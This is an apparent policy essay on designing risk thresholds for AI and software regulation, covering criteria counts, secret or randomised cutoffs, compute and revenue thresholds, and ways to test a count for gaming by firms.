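The simplest version for a count is to add up the criteria met by all the software used for the same decision. Suppose a developer sells a scoring tool and a data-matching tool separately, and each meets a different criterion. If a bank uses both to decide on loans, its process meets two. The GDPR already requires the bank to assess its own processing, so the developer cannot lower the bank's count just by selling the tools separately. The bank could lower it only by treating the two steps as unrelated.

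*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes less obvious ways of changing a product's label. A firm could pass an AI system's output through conventional software with fixed rules, then argue that the result does not come from AI. It could also run the system outside the EU and have a person there read the output before sending a decision to Europe. The paper recommends that EU lawmakers state clearly that the AI Act covers such arrangements. It also recommends independent risk assessments, because many of these arguments work only if firms classify themselves.

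A broad look-through rule makes a count less predictable. A developer can't know what other software its customers will combine with its product, so it would be unfair to make the developer count a customer's whole process. A narrower rule could apply only to products that the same company, or companies it controls, supplies for one purpose. Unrelated developers could still sell the parts separately, leaving the customer to count them.

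A similar rule could require an organisation to recount the criteria when its system reaches a set number of users or adds a source of data. This could capture growth after the first count, much as averaging bank data captures activity outside a single reporting date.

### Secret and randomised rules

A regulator could hide the criteria or the cutoff to make a count harder to game, but hiding the cutoff doesn't always help. In the escape model, suppose a system meets A, B and C, and its developer thinks cutoffs of two and three are equally likely. Accepting the review costs 5. Removing A costs 1 and leaves a 50% chance of a review, for an expected cost of 3.5. Removing A and B costs 3 and avoids the review under either cutoff, so the developer removes both. If the cutoff is two, hiding it makes no difference, because the developer would have removed both anyway. If it is three, the developer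 has removed one more criterion than it needed to, which makes its answers less informative if the changes are cosmetic.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a decision-maker that judges people one after another and adjusts its rule as it learns. People cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. The paper proves that hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes, in some cases by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people give to older rules. This factor is about 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the factor equals the largest number of different starting profiles that people can disguise as the same one.

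Hiding the rule causes mistakes because it makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. When people know the rule, those who can't pass it have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features. If they have to guess the rule, they may make useless changes that hide those features. The proof assumes that some available rule would classify everyone correctly and that the decision-maker learns the right answer after each case. A regulator seldom has either advantage, so the result is a reason to be wary of secrecy but doesn't estimate its effect.

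Another option is to choose the rule at random, for example by drawing a different cutoff each year. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, found that this helps only in some conditions. If a perfect rule exists, randomisation can reduce mistakes over a short series of cases, but in the worst case it gives no advantage over a long enough series. If no perfect rule exists, a suitable random method can learn as fast as the best possible method would if nobody gamed the rule.

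Their simplest method usually draws a rule from those that still fit the evidence. Occasionally it accepts everyone, so nobody has a reason to change their features and the decision-maker can observe the true ones. A regulator could do something similar by collecting answers for research and promising not to use them to require a review.

The benefit depends on announcing the drawn rule before people respond. Hutton and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the decision-maker's extra mistakes per case can then shrink towards zero. If the rule stays hidden, the total number of extra mistakes can keep growing in proportion to the number of cases.

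Public law limits both approaches. A firm must be able to find out what the law requires before an authority can punish it for disobeying. In 2009 the Court of Justice of the EU held that an unpublished list of items banned from aircraft cabins could not impose obligations on passengers. A secret cutoff would face the same objection, and a court could not easily check whether an official had applied it correctly.

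Assigning duties at random conflicts with equal treatment, since two firms with identical products could have different obligations for no reason related to risk. Random inspection is easier to defend because both firms have the same duty and the same chance of being inspected. Regulators can therefore keep some inspection methods private and choose whom to inspect at random, as long as they publish the criteria and the cutoff.

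### Computation, spending and revenue

A regulator can also make gaming harder by choosing measures that developers cannot easily redescribe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of threshold for AI models. It advises policymakers to start with the kind that best matches the law's purpose, then consider when developers will know the figure and whether outsiders can check it.

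| What the threshold measures | Example | When the figure is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Small firms can build influential models |
| Cost | Computation used in training | Before training, as an estimate | It does not reflect how people use the model |
| The model's abilities | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Experts may disagree about which tests to trust |
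| Impact | Number of business users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

Computation is a popular measure because established methods exist for calculating it and a developer can estimate it before training. A developer can't reduce the figure by rewriting a product description, and the companies that run the data centres may be able to confirm it.

Training computation is still an imperfect measure of risk. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take only 10²⁵ in two years, so a fixed threshold would soon miss models it was meant to cover. Brundage and colleagues add that early rules focused on pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. Other uses of computation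 have since become more important, including reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and the extra processing a model does while answering a question.

Developers can also make it hard to establish how many operations were used in training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* points out that spreading training over many separate devices could give a developer a plausible excuse for not knowing the total. It recommends technical standards for counting operations in such cases.

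Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computation thresholds "should not be used alone" and may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, one for general abilities and others for particular dangers, any one of which would be enough to require an audit. A small model that scores poorly on general tests but is good at designing pathogens would then still need an audit. This is equivalent to a set of overrides, so it also adds false alarms. One remedy they mention is to let expert regulators grant exemptions quickly.

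Current laws combine measures in different ways. The EU presumes systemic risk from computation alone, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

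The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a spending test of $100 million in computing costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's tests of computation and revenue. It takes effect in January 2027.

A developer can avoid California's heaviest duties by staying below either the computation threshold or the revenue threshold. A company with $400 million in revenue would avoid them even if it trained a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation. But the revenue test spares small firms the expense of complying. Revenue is also hard to disguise, because companies report it for tax and accounting purposes, and the test includes affiliates, so a developer can't get below the threshold by splitting revenue between subsidiaries.

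Both research groups want legislators to make thresholds easy to change. Bommasani and colleagues stress that regulators should be able to replace the measure as well as raise or lower the number. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, although these take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

These measures are much less useful for ordinary products. Software that ranks job applicants may need little computation, and a small firm can use it to harm thousands of people. The nearest equivalent for a DPIA count would be to replace "large scale" with a number of people, such as 10,000 a year. An inspector could check that figure, but it would create a new cutoff, and some firms would stay just below it.

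### A test of the count and its safeguards

A regulator could find out which safeguards it needs by testing its count on real systems. It would have to record the answer to every criterion for every system, including those below the cutoff, because the total alone doesn't show which criteria overlap. Canada's published assessments include individual answers, but there are too few assessments for most of this testing.

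Suppose organisations file answers for 2,000 systems. Of these, 500 meet at least two criteria and get a full review. Inspectors also review a random 300 of the other 1,500. They should judge risk without knowing how many criteria each system meets, using a definition of high risk that does not just repeat the criteria. Two inspectors should independently assess some of the same systems to show how consistent their judgements are.

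If reviewers find 200 high-risk systems above the cutoff and 15 in a one-in-five sample of the systems below it, the rule has missed about 75 high-risk systems and caught about 73% of the total. With a sample of this size, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 40 to 120.

The inspectors should also answer the nine questions themselves. They might find that nine of the 15 missed systems met two criteria and that their developers had answered wrongly. Audits or clearer definitions could catch those. If the other six met only one criterion even on the inspectors' count, the regulator would need an override or a new criterion to catch them.

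The regulator can use the same data to detect overlap by estimating the correlations between criteria separately among high-risk and low-risk systems, with each sampled system properly weighted. Nine criteria form 36 pairs, so about two would look correlated by chance under the usual 5% significance test. The regulator should therefore count a correlated pair as a family only if the two criteria also share an obvious underlying fact.

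Bunching is harder to detect in a criteria count than in firm sizes. Researchers can see that an unusual number of French firms have 49 employees because neighbouring sizes show what to expect. A count has only ten possible values, so a large number of systems that meet one criterion may be normal. Earlier versions of the same products would provide a better comparison. If 300 designs met two or more criteria and 90 of those products met only one at launch, inspectors could check whether those 90 had changed in substance or only in description.

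The regulator could then compare rules on the same systems. In the invented results below, each false alarm adds one to the loss and each missed case adds either one or ten.

| Rule | Reviews | False alarms | Missed cases | Loss if a missed case counts as 1 | Loss if it counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria | 500 | 300 | 75 | 375 | 1,050 |
| Two families | 420 | 245 | 100 | 345 | 1,245 |
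| Two criteria, plus one override | 540 | 325 | 60 | 385 | 925 |
| One criterion | 1,400 | 1,135 | 10 | 1,145 | 1,235 |

Counting families does best if both errors are equally bad, and adding an override does best if missed cases are ten times as bad. The regulator has to choose this ratio before it sees the results, or it could pick the ratio that favours its preferred rule. It should also test the chosen rule on systems it did not use in the design, because an override can fit one set of cases by luck.

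Inspectors' judgements are still only predictions of harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers be required to report harmful incidents and that users be able to report them voluntarily. These reports could show whether systems that inspectors considered safe later hurt people, and reveal dangers that no criterion covers. The records would be incomplete, since even compulsory reporting of vaccine reactions has had low compliance.

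Developers would also respond to a new rule, so a comparison based on answers given under the old one may overstate how well the new rule would work. The regulator could introduce the new rule in one sector a year before another and repeat the random reviews in both. If missed cases rose only in the first sector, and mainly among products whose descriptions had recently changed, gaming would be the likely cause.
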